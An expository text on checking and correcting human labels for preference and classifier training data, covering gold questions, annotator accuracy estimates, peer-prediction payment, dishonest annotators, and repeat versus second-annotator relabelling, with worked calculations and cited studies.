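Here d is the sum of the squared differences between all the annotators' labels, and α sets how strongly disagreement lowers an item's weight. With labels of +1 and −1 and an α of 0.1, an item on which three annotators split 2–1 has about a third of the weight of a unanimous one. This weighting makes sense if disagreement means an item is hard, but on a question of taste it makes the model learn least from the cases where people differ.

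The developer can answer the objection better by keeping the distribution of annotators' judgments. If seven of ten annotators prefer the detailed response, the developer records a softened label of 0.7 instead of a win for that response. Drawing one annotator's label at random for each comparison also works, because minority judgments then appear in the training data about as often as they do among the annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) samples labels this way from MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts with relevant graduate degrees judged each of 10,461 comparisons. It does so to imitate ordinary training data, which usually has one label per comparison.

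*Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts in MultiPref gave different answers 50.1% of the time, so on about half of the comparisons the experts' "majority" depends entirely on how the developer breaks ties. One tie-breaking rule changed the resulting ranking of six language models, but the opposite rule did not. This is good evidence that voting can produce arbitrary labels, but it doesn't show that models trained on the full distribution of annotators' answers turn out better.

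Five votes give only a rough estimate of the distribution of opinion. If three of five people prefer an answer, the true share who prefer it could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A softened label also mixes opinions with errors, since an 80–20 split can come from a real minority or from one careless answer in five. To tell which, a developer can look at who cast the minority votes and ask those people again.

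The result also depends on who takes part and what they are asked. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and told them that the study relied on their genuine opinions. If annotators are instead asked which answer most people would choose, those with a minority view may not express it in their votes.

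Few datasets allow this kind of analysis. *Whose Gold?* found that preference data with several labels per item rarely keeps each annotator's answers. In PRISM, only one person rated each conversation, so there is nothing to compare. If a dataset stores only the majority label, nobody can recover the individual answers. Storing every answer with an anonymous annotator number avoids this problem, takes almost no extra resources, and still lets the developer calculate a majority.

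## Checking against answers known to be right

When most annotators make the same mistake, a majority vote confirms it and a classifier trained on their labels learns it. To find such mistakes, a developer needs trusted data, meaning items whose labels are known to be right. The developer can use these items as gold questions to measure an annotator's accuracy, or to check how reliable a flagging model's probabilities are. Including them in training can also correct for errors in the other labels.

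### Where trusted answers come from

A computer can settle some questions, for example by running a program to see whether it works. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people and language models checked preference comparisons together, found that language models with tools were more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding. People with this help scored 87% on one measure and 77% on another, compared with 81% and 76% for people working alone.

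Most other trusted answers come from experts, who also make mistakes. Suppose two experts are each right on 95% of comparisons and err independently. They agree on 90.5% of comparisons, and about 1 in 360 of their shared answers is wrong. If the developer keeps only those answers, each trusted item requires about 2.2 expert labels. This rule also tends to remove the hardest items, so the trusted set is easier than the annotators' ordinary work.

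Preference comparisons often have no defined correct answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. A developer can still build a trusted set from pairs in which one response is worse by any reasonable standard, for instance because it ignores the request.

### How many gold questions are enough

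Suppose each gold answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an annotator with true accuracy p, one score has a variance of p(1 − p). The measured accuracy is the average of n scores, and averaging independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

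At an accuracy p of 0.8, p(1 − p) is 0.16, so the standard error is 0.08 with 25 questions and 0.04 with 100. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value.

| Gold questions | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Usual range of the measurement | Chance that this annotator scores at least as well as one with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 64–96% | about 21% |
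| 100 | 0.04 | 72–88% | about 3% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 76–84% | under 0.01% |

Halving the uncertainty in an annotator's estimated accuracy takes four times as many gold questions. Answering 100 of them adds 10% to the work of an annotator who labels 1,000 comparisons, but triples the work of one who labels only 50.

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) lists the error rates of individual workers in 14 public datasets. In five of them the rates run from 0% to 100%, but those are the five in which some workers gave only one label, so their error rate had to be either 0% or 100%. The Bird dataset is more informative because all 39 workers labelled the same 108 items. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 68%, which is too wide a spread to be due to chance, since the standard error is at most 5 points. Each item had two possible answers, so the worker who was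 wrong 68% of the time did worse than a coin toss and had probably misunderstood the task.

### Choosing and hiding the questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for gold questions about preferences. The answer should be nearly certain, and the question should look like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they use a reward model to score every comparison:

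certainty = 2 × |P(A preferred to B) − 0.5|

One suggested approach is to pick the comparisons with the highest scores and have experts screen them. On most of the six preference datasets, the reward model matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of cases among the 10% of comparisons where its confidence was highest.

In practice the two requirements conflict, because the comparisons with the most certain answers are also the easiest. Suppose the annotator who made 200 errors in 1,000 comparisons is right on 95% of the clear half and 65% of the rest. If the gold questions all came from the clear half, the developer would estimate this person's accuracy at 95% and expect only 50 errors.

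A reward model's faults also carry over into its gold questions. If it overrates confident answers, some of the questions will have the wrong answer marked as correct, and careful annotators will fail them. An annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers will probably pass, since these are questions a model could answer easily. The developer needs questions that attentive people get right but language models get wrong to catch that annotator.

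Gold questions stop working when annotators recognise them. If the same 20 questions go to 500 people while each ordinary item goes to three, annotators can identify the gold questions by comparing which items they received. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that a small set invites such attacks, and recommend a few tens to a hundred questions. A developer can also replace the questions regularly and look for annotators who do much better on old ones than on new ones. Testing people only at the start partly avoids this problem, but *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) points out that an entrance exam adds to the cost and doesn't guarantee effort afterwards.

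#### A trial with paid annotators

Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each annotator judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Those who got both gold questions right earned a bonus of half the base pay. The gold questions looked like the other pairs for 45 annotators, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with an instruction naming the response to select, as attention checks in surveys often do.

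| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold answers right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one gold answer wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Carried an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking questions better separate good annotators from poor ones. This is plausible, but with 45 people per group and seven pairs each, a 4-point difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. The instructions also contradicted the task. One told annotators to select a response with advice on humiliating a former partner online, so an annotator who conscientiously chose the safer response would have failed the check.

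Annotators who failed were still right on more than 80% of the other pairs, so two gold questions are too few to justify dismissing anyone.

### Weighting votes by measured accuracy

Dawid and Skene's method has to infer annotators' accuracy from how often they agree. If gold questions have already measured accuracy, a developer can calculate the most likely answer directly. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya, 2024) does this by multiplying the odds that each annotator is right. Suppose an annotator with 95% accuracy chooses response A, and two with 70% accuracy choose B. The odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 for A and (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 for B, so A has a 78% probability of being right even though most annotators chose B. The system asks more annotators until this probability passes a threshold.

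In simulations with annotators who were 80% to 100% accurate, the method had an error rate of 0.83% with 2.75 labels per item, compared with 0.86% for a majority vote with five labels per item. A vote that stopped once three annotators agreed would need only about 3.3 labels at an average accuracy of 90%, so the method saves fewer labels than the comparison with five suggests. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that provides image labelling, also didn't count the work of measuring the annotators' accuracy. The simulated annotators erred independently, so the results don't show what happens when annotators make the same mistake.

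### Expert checks compared with repeated questions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, consider preferences that have no correct answer. They measure an annotator's care instead of accuracy. In their model, the annotator considers each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. When careful annotators judge a pair, they choose each response as often as the whole population would. The developer can compare the annotator's labels with an expert's, or repeat some pairs and compare the annotator's two answers:

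agreement with the expert = (1 + c̄η) / 2

agreement with the annotator's own earlier answer = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

The average c̄ is high when careful annotators and the expert strongly prefer the same responses. It is the mean over all pairs of 4(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert, respectively, prefer response A. The parameter δ measures how unstable a careful annotator's own preferences are, from 0 if they always repeat their answer to 1 if their second answer is random.

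The table compares someone who is careful on every pair with someone who is careful on 80% of them. The last column estimates how many checks a developer needs to distinguish the two, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, opinion split 70–30 | 58.0% | 56.4% | about 10,000 |
| Expert, opinion split 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
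| Repeated pair, δ = 0.02 | 99.0% | 89.2% | about 60 |
| Repeated pair, δ = 0.64 | 68.0% | 64.4% | about 1,900 |

Comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's can't reveal much about the annotator's care when careful people disagree with each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues used existing preference data and models to estimate how opinion divides in four datasets, and calculated the fewest checks that any expert-based test could need. For three datasets, the minimum was 100 to 500 checks per annotator. That is far below the 10,000 in the table because their calculation allows the expert to know exactly how the population divides on each pair. The fourth dataset needed many fewer checks because most of its pairs have a clear winner. They argue that a company that can afford to inspect hundreds of labels per annotator every week could simply hire the experts as annotators, and would then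 need a way to check the experts.

According to the model, repeated questions are the better check whenever 1 − δ is greater than c̄, and their advantage is largest on ambiguous data. The result depends on δ, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They used 0.02 in their main payment simulations and also tried other values. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, people asked again after three days gave the same preference only 68% of the time. If they judged carefully both times, δ was 0.64, and expert checks on clear pairs would work much better than repeated questions. The true δ may be somewhat lower, because some of the changed answers were ties, which the model doesn't allow.

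The same 68% also fits people whose preferences never change but who pay attention to only 36% of the pairs. Repetition measures care and stability together, so a developer who doesn't know δ can't work out η. The model also assumes that careless people answer at random, so a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer response, would count as care.

### Paying for measured quality

In both papers, Liu and co-authors also study how a company should pay annotators when it can check only n of their labels. The company announces a payment rule, and the annotator then decides how much care to take. A bonus rule pays an extra sum to everyone who passes the check, while proportional pay rises with the share of checked labels that pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure the company's loss relative to an ideal in which it can observe care directly. They show that this loss shrinks in proportion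 to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus rule and to 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the loss to about 42% of its former size with a bonus and to 25% with proportional pay.

The loss arises because annotators dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to pay them more to accept it. If they didn't mind the risk, proportional pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. Under a bonus rule, the risk shrinks slowly as checks are added, because annotators adjust to the test. If the pass mark is 80% and there are 25 gold questions, an annotator needs an accuracy of about 90% to be 97% sure of the bonus. With 100 questions, 86% gives roughly the same chance, so the annotator can take less care. The company can raise the pass mark, but that increases the risk of missing the bonus again.

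Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the result for bonuses to many other ways of measuring quality. These are mathematical results about how fast the loss shrinks, and they don't predict how much better real annotators would work. The trial on Prolific doesn't show this either, because both groups were offered the same bonus.

### Calibrating the flagging model

Trusted data can also correct overconfident flags. Suppose a reward model gives its preferred response a probability of about 90% in 200 trusted comparisons, but the experts agree with it on only 150, or 75%. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every reward gap by the same number. A probability of 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2 and 75% to a gap of 1.1, so here the number is 2. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of suspicious comparisons, but it shows how many are worth re-checking.

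This also depends on who gave the label. If the annotator and the model err independently and contradict each other on a comparison, the chance that the annotator is wrong is

m(1 − a) / (m(1 − a) + (1 − m)a)

where m is the model's calibrated probability and a is the annotator's accuracy on gold questions. With m at 75%, a contradicted label is wrong 67% of the time if the annotator is 60% accurate, 43% of the time at 80% and only 14% of the time at 95%. Without calibration, the developer would use 90% for m and expect 69% of the second annotator's contradicted labels to be wrong.

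The trusted comparisons must be new to the model and as varied as the ordinary ones. Comparisons that a reward model selected because it scored them with high confidence are unsuitable, since they include none of the harder cases on which the model needs testing.

### Tracing errors back to training labels

Most flagging methods miss consistent errors. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) presents a method called DUTI that can find them with very few trusted answers. DUTI searches for the smallest change to the training labels that would make a model trained on them predict the trusted answers correctly. An expert then checks the changed labels, which are treated as suspicious.

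The researchers illustrate this with an invented example about students from the Harry Potter books. The labels record whether the Ministry of Magic hired each student, and past decisions were biased against well-educated students from non-magical families. A classifier trained on these records learns the bias, so the unfair decisions don't stand out as errors. The researchers then add two students with trusted labels that reflect fair decisions, based only on education. Two examples are too few to teach a classifier the fair rule, but DUTI can use them to flag the biased records.

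Trying every combination of changes would take far too long, so DUTI allows a label to change partially, for instance to 70% "hired". It then minimises the sum

loss on trusted items + loss on relabelled training items + γ × average change per label

where each loss measures how badly the retrained model fits the items. A high γ makes changes expensive. DUTI starts with a γ just low enough for the first labels to change, then halves it repeatedly until the number of flagged labels exceeds what the expert is willing to check. Labels that change early rank highest, and DUTI also suggests a new label for each.

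DUTI requires a model with a single best solution, such as logistic regression, so it can't be used to retrain a whole neural network. A developer might still apply it to a simple classifier that takes a language model's embeddings as input. The researchers also had to simulate labelling errors in their real datasets, because they knew of no public dataset with both wrong labels and their corrections. CINCER also traces doubts back to earlier labels, but relies on the annotator instead of trusted data.

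### Correcting the training

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, leave the wrong labels in place and change how the model learns from them. Their method, gold loss correction, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels, so that it predicts what annotators would record.
2. Apply it to the trusted items and average its predictions for each true class. This gives a table of how often annotators record each label for each class.
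3. Train a new classifier to predict the true class. For untrusted items, use the table to convert its prediction into a prediction of the recorded label before comparing the two. For trusted items, compare its prediction with the trusted answer directly.

Suppose the table shows that annotators label 30% of unsafe messages as safe and 5% of safe messages as unsafe. If the new classifier gives a message a 90% probability of being unsafe, the probability that its label is "unsafe" should be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 63.5%. With this adjustment, the many unsafe messages labeled "safe" no longer push the classifier toward classifying such messages as safe.

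Hendrycks and colleagues report that this clearly outperformed earlier methods on images and text, with several types and amounts of noise. Most previous work had assumed that no labels could be trusted. The correction treats all items of a class alike, however, and this limits its use for preference comparisons. If the order of the two responses is random, "first is better" and "second is better" have the same error rate, and the table contains only one number, the overall noise rate ε:

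P(label favours A) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(r(A) − r(B))

Gold loss correction can compensate for labellers' random slips but not for a habit of favouring confident answers, because the habit affects some pairs much more than others. *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019) used a small trusted set to estimate a separate weight and a new label for every training example. A developer could also have somebody re-check the labels of examples with low weights, an option gold loss correction doesn't offer.

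### Dishonest annotators

Some annotators deliberately give false answers and may coordinate them. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, ask how many trusted ratings a developer needs to pick out good items in spite of this. A fraction α of the annotators is reliable. The rest can answer however they like, work together and know how the reliable ones behave. The developer wants to select the best fraction β of the items and accepts an average quality up to ε below the true best, on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of annotators and items, this succeeds with a probability of at least 99% if

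ratings per annotator ≥ constant × 1 / (βα³ε⁴)

ratings by the developer ≥ constant × log(1 / (αβε)) / (βε²)

Neither number grows with the size of the dataset, and the method works even when reliable annotators are a minority. It looks for large groups of annotators who rank items the same way. The reliable annotators form one such group, and at most 1/α separate groups can be that large, so a few of the developer's own ratings are enough to identify the reliable group. Two annotators rarely rate the same item, so the method can't compare them directly and instead estimates the missing ratings from patterns across all the ratings. It also limits every annotator to the same share of top ratings, since a spammer could otherwise gain influence by rating half of the items as excellent.

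The result assumes that reliable annotators err independently and rank the items roughly as the developer would, though some may be stricter than others. It also assumes that the developer assigns items at random and rates the trusted items only after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest annotators can't adapt to those ratings.

The method needs few trusted ratings but a great many ordinary ones. With α and β at 0.5, ε at 0.1 and both constants set to 1, the developer rates about 740 items and each annotator rates 160,000. The true constants may be quite different, but halving ε would still multiply the annotators' work by 16 and the developer's by slightly more than 4. Steinhardt and colleagues think their figure for the developer is close to the minimum and their figure for annotators is probably higher than necessary. The theorem is therefore best read as proof that a small trusted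 set can make up for a dishonest majority, not as a plan for collecting labels. On questions of taste, the method would also discard honest annotators whose preferences differ from the developer's.

### Paying for agreement without trusted data

If no trusted answers exist, a developer can pay annotators according to how their answers relate to those of others. This is called peer prediction, after a method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005. Paying people just to agree doesn't work, since everyone could earn the full amount by always choosing the first response. Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 scheme therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. In a simple version, two annotators earn one unit if they give the same answer to a comparison, and lose one if their answers to two different comparisons match.

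| What both annotators do | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement on different comparisons | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully, with 80% accuracy | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the first response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The scheme pays nothing for random or constant answers, but it pays annotators who agree to always pick the longer response almost three times as much as careful ones. If length is unrelated to quality and annotators are paired at random, an annotator earns more by following this rule once about 26% of the others do. Annotators can also coordinate without talking to each other if they all paste in answers from the same chatbot.

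Honest annotators with unusual tastes lose money. If 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers, someone who always prefers short ones agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 30% of the time and earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average.

Checking whether annotators agree isn't enough to detect collusion. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that when reliable annotators are a minority, dishonest ones can copy their whole pattern of ratings but apply it to the wrong items. The developer then can't tell the two groups apart without rating some items too. A short test is enough to catch cruder tricks, such as always picking the longer response. If the test has 25 gold questions with a pass mark of 17, and length is unrelated to quality, someone using this trick passes about 5% of the time, while an annotator with 80% accuracy passes about 95% of the time.

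## Choosing between the same annotator, other annotators and an expert

A developer can send a flagged label back to the annotator who gave it, to another annotator or to an expert. Experts find the most errors, but they are expensive and often unavailable. The choice between the original annotator and another annotator depends mainly on how many errors are slips and how many reflect the original annotator's actual views.

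### What a second answer is worth

In the earlier example, the annotator always repeated a persistent error. In practice, somebody with a wrong view will sometimes record the right answer by accident. Suppose an annotator compares pairs of responses that each have a correct answer. They hold a persistent wrong view of 12.5% of the pairs, and every time they answer there is an independent 10% chance that they record the opposite of what they think. A label is then wrong if the annotator records a wrong view or slips on a right one:

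error rate = 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.1125 + 0.0875 = 20%

The annotator now answers again without seeing the first label. If the label was wrong because of a wrong view, the second answer differs only 10% of the time. If it was wrong because of a slip, the second answer differs 90% of the time. The repeat therefore contradicts this share of the wrong labels:

(0.1125 × 0.1 + 0.0875 × 0.9) / 0.20 = 45%

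The same calculation for right labels gives a false alarm rate of 11.25%. A different annotator with the same accuracy and independent errors contradicts 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones.

There is a quicker way to get these figures. When two answers to a two-way question differ, exactly one of them is wrong. If both answers are equally accurate on average, the first is the wrong one in half of the disagreements, so

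share of wrong labels exposed = disagreement rate / (2 × error rate)

The annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer on 18% of the pairs, and 0.18 / 0.40 is 45%. Two independent annotators disagree on 32%, and 0.32 / 0.40 is 80%. If two people are equally accurate, it is therefore better to ask the one who disagrees with the first label more often. A developer can measure this disagreement rate without trusted data.

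The table applies these rates to the batch of 100 flagged labels, of which 50 are wrong. The expert errs 5% of the time.

| Who gives the second answer | Wrong labels contradicted | Right labels contradicted | Chance of error after a contradiction | Chance of error after a confirmation | Errors left if the second answer replaces the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | 22.5 | 5.6 | 80% | 38% | 33 |
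| Another annotator | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| Expert | 47.5 | 2.5 | 95% | 5% | 5 |

A contradiction from the same annotator is as strong evidence of a wrong label as one from a colleague, because both are four times as likely to contradict a wrong label as a right one. But the same annotator's confirmations are weaker evidence than a colleague's. A label the first annotator repeats is still wrong 38% of the time, so the developer can act on the changes but shouldn't treat the rest of the batch as checked. More repeats barely help. Even if the annotator answered often enough for the developer to know their view of every pair with certainty, about 29 labels would stay wrong, more than after a single answer from a colleague.

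These results assume that the first answer is hidden, that flagged items are no harder than others, and that the flags catch slips and wrong views in proportion to how common they are. The last assumption is doubtful, since flagging models find scattered errors more easily than consistent ones. If more than about 77% of the wrong labels in the batch are slips, the original annotator becomes the better choice, because they raise fewer false alarms. If all of them are slips, asking the original annotator again leaves 11 errors, while asking a colleague still leaves 20.

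A developer can estimate the mix from two measurements, the annotator's self-consistency c on repeated items and their error rate on gold questions:

slip rate = (1 − √(2c − 1)) / 2

share of wrong views = (error rate − slip rate) / (1 − 2 × slip rate)

An annotator who gives the same answer on 82% of repeated items has a slip rate of 10%. If the same annotator has an error rate of 20% on gold questions, they hold the wrong view on 12.5% of the items. This estimate is rough if they have answered only a few dozen gold questions.

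### When annotators share wrong views

Another annotator who holds the same wrong view will confirm the wrong label, just as the first annotator would. The next table compares annotators with independent views to annotators who all think alike, on the assumption that the expert doesn't share the annotators' mistakes.

| Who answers | Errors left, independent views | Errors left, identical views |
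|---|---|---|
| Same annotator, once | 33 | 33 |
| Another annotator, once | 20 | 33 |
| Majority of three other annotators | 10 | 30 |
| Expert, once | 5 | 5 |

Real groups fall somewhere in between, and some of the best measurements come from medicine. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019), 187 pathologists sorted skin samples into five categories of severity. The 240 samples were deliberately weighted towards serious cases, and three experienced pathologists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each. Single pathologists disagreed with the reference 47.9% of the time. Adding a second opinion, and a third if the first two differed, reduced this only to 44.8%.

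The second opinions cut the share of cases that pathologists rated too severe from 6.3% to 3.1%. The share they rated too mild stayed the same, at almost 42%. In the most severe category, a single pathologist gave too mild a diagnosis in 27.9% of cases. If that error had been equally likely on every sample, a majority of three would have made it in 19% of cases. The measured rate was 26.0%, so the pathologists tended to make this error on the same samples.

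Specialist training made more difference than additional opinions. Pathologists who specialised in skin misclassified 43.5% of thin invasive melanomas, compared with 66.2% for general pathologists, while second opinions from the whole group lowered the average error rate from 57.2% to 52.4%. The specialists may have done better partly because they shared the training and habits of the people who set the reference diagnoses.

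Second opinions worked much better in *External quality assessment*, which compared Chinese laboratories that score breast cancer samples for certain proteins. Second opinions there raised agreement with the reference scores from 80.9% to 90.9%.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them. In the first round, these examiners had wrongly ruled out a match in 8.8% of their comparisons of matching prints. When they were retested on pairs they had got wrong in this way, they repeated the error 30% of the time. If the errors had all been random slips, only about 9% would have recurred, so some came from the examiner's judgement or the difficulty of the prints. Most of the errors did not recur, but examiners could also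 answer "inconclusive", and most changed decisions were to that answer.

Different examiners often missed the same matches. False matches, where an examiner declared a match between prints from different fingers, were much rarer. No two examiners made this error on the same pair, and none of the four false matches in the retests recurred. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that a second look by anyone may catch a false match, while a missed match needs a more carefully chosen reviewer.

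### Is one annotator equivalent to a pool?

Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, claim that having the same annotator re-label doubtful items is mathematically equivalent to asking a pool of annotators. They found that active learning with a neural network can do worse than random selection when the annotator makes mistakes, because the items it chooses have a large influence on what the network learns. Their remedy is to spend 20% of the labelling budget on re-labelling.

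Their argument is about average error rates. If the developer picks annotator i with probability pᵢ, and this annotator errs at a rate of αᵢ, a random answer from the pool is wrong with probability

α = Σ pᵢαᵢ

A re-check depends on how often two answers are both wrong, which the average error rate doesn't determine. If that average is α, a single answer is equally likely to be wrong whether it comes from one annotator or from a group. In the example above, every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, but two independent people are both wrong on 4% of the items, while one person who answers twice is wrong both times on 11%.

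Forhad and Shi also use a Poisson distribution to calculate how quickly errors disappear. They give the chance of k wrong answers on one item as e^(−α)αᵏ/k!, which is about 0.1% for an error rate of 20% and three answers. Even if errors were independent, all three answers would be wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The annotator with persistent wrong views would give three wrong answers 9.2% of the time. They call their formula a first-order approximation and acknowledge that real errors may be correlated, but the claimed equivalence fails when errors are correlated.

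#### What the experiments tested

Forhad and Shi used four image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday photographs and tissue samples. In the main experiments, 30% of the labels were wrong, each replaced with a different class chosen at random. The system looked for labels near the boundary between two classes and labels that didn't fit similar images. It could send each item back up to three times. These re-checks took 20% of the budget, and new labels took the rest.

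| Collection | Accuracy late in training, targeted re-labelling | Accuracy late in training, random re-labelling | Wrong labels corrected, targeted | Wrong labels corrected, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95% | 88% | 39% | 11% |
| Clothing | 74% | 69% | 20% | 10% |
| Photographs | 47% | 43% | 17% | 12% |

In all four collections, targeted re-labelling also beat using the whole budget for new labels. When only 10% of the labels were wrong, the re-labelling methods performed about equally well.

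No human annotators took part. The same noise function produced the first and repeat labels, and the results imply that it drew a fresh answer each time. Of all the wrong labels on the digits, the system selected 43% and corrected 39%, or about nine in ten of those it selected. An annotator with persistent wrong views would have repeated many of these errors.

Another test used more realistic confusions, such as 7s labelled as 1s. After 50 rounds, the model was 84.9% accurate with targeted re-labelling, 74.2% with random re-labelling and 70.1% with none. Although these errors had a consistent direction, the improvement suggests that a mislabelled 7 could be labelled correctly each time it was re-labelled. But a person who can't tell a certain style of 7 from a 1 would mislabel the same image again.

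The experiments are good evidence for targeted re-labelling when errors are slips. If all errors are independent slips, one annotator is as useful as a pool with the same error rate. The developer has to measure whether that holds for a particular person.

### One person's second guess and another person's first

Psychologists have compared asking the same person again with asking someone else, using numerical estimates instead of labels. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess gives roughly a tenth of the benefit of another person's guess, and a second guess after three weeks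 gives roughly a third.

In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with preregistered methods. They had 471 students guess a second time immediately and 140 do so three weeks later.

| Experiment | Reduction in squared error, second guess at once | Reduction in squared error, second guess after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | 8% | 18% |
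| Steegen and colleagues | 8% | 10% |

The reductions compare the average with the first guess. Averaging still helped in the replication, but the evidence that waiting increases the benefit was mixed. In the original study, the delay clearly helped only when the average was compared with the first guess, while in the replication it helped only when the average was compared with the second. Second guesses were less accurate than first guesses in both studies, perhaps because participants had to name a different number. A developer who replaced the first guess with the second would therefore have lost accuracy.

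*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) is the largest comparison. It analysed almost 1.2 million guesses from three years of a contest in which a Dutch casino chain offered €100,000 for the best estimate of the number of objects in a large container. Averaging the guesses of two people reduced the error more than averaging ten guesses from one person.

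Their explanation splits the error of a guess into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias and random noise. Let the personal bias have variance τ² across people and the noise have variance σ². Averaging unlimited guesses from one person removes the noise but leaves τ². Averaging over T people leaves (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

T = 1 + σ²/τ²

After removing the effect of learning between guesses, the researchers estimated T at about 1.5. Personal bias therefore had about twice the variance of the noise, and averaging even unlimited guesses from one person would reduce error less than averaging one guess each from two people. Compared with a typical single guess, averaging two guesses from one person reduced squared error by 16% to 18% if the person made both at once, and by about 30% if the guesses were more than five weeks apart. People chose when to guess again, so other differences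 between them may explain part of the larger reduction after a delay.

Neither method removes the shared bias. In 2015, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was still 86% too high, even though that kind of average suits such lopsided data.

Training can further reduce the value of asking the same person again. In Fiechter and Kornell (2021), *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, people saw between 50 and 100 stars for two seconds and estimated their number. Among 63 untrained people, averaging one person's guesses helped, and averaging over several people helped more. Another 62 people first did 12 practice rounds with feedback, which cut their squared error to about a fifth. Each person's repeated guesses then varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, while averaging over different people still did. Skilled annotators may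 well be consistent in the same way, although 12 rounds of practice aren't enough to make someone an expert.

These ratios don't apply directly to labels, because ratings can be averaged but a choice between two responses has to be settled by majority vote. The division of error into random noise and personal bias is still useful, since random noise corresponds to slips and personal bias to persistent wrong views.

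### What each check costs

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem as deciding which annotator should answer which question and when, to minimise the cost of the labels plus the cost of the trained model's mistakes. Suppose an expert's label costs as much as ten ordinary ones, the ratio that Tan and colleagues assumed for pathologists and students. For the 100 flagged labels, a vote of three other annotators costs about 232 ordinary labels and leaves 10 errors if their views are independent. The expert costs as much as 1,000 ordinary labels and leaves 5 errors, so each additional correction costs about 140 ordinary labels.

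If all annotators think alike, the vote leaves 30 errors and the expert still leaves 5. Each extra error the expert corrects then costs only about as much as 31 ordinary labels. Adjudicating only the labels on which two annotators disagree would be cheaper, but it would leave about 29 errors here, because the annotators agree on most of the wrong labels.

### Which check to use in which setting

The best order of checks depends on who is available and whether the developer has trusted data.

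| Setting | Order of checks | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One user judging personal taste | Hidden repeat with the responses swapped, then a softened label | The choice depends on a factual claim |
| One scarce specialist | Automatic checks, a small set of hidden repeats, then a second specialist for a sample | Frequent changes of answer make more repeats worthwhile |
| Crowd, no trusted data | Another annotator, then more until one answer leads | Signs that the crowd shares a mistake |
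| Crowd, some trusted data | Gold questions and an expert audit of unanimous labels, then weighted votes | Many errors in the audit |
| Partly dishonest crowd | Gold questions before any vote, then votes among those who pass | Dishonest annotators who lie about only one topic |

#### One user judging personal taste

If a label records which response a user prefers, only that user can say whether it is right. Unless they misunderstood the task, their errors are slips, so asking them again is as useful as asking another annotator about a factual question. A 20% slip rate would fit *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. At that rate, if half of the labels in a batch are wrong, a user's second answer is right 80% of the time, whether or not it matches the first. The developer can record the second answer as a softened label of 0.8 instead of asking the user a third time.

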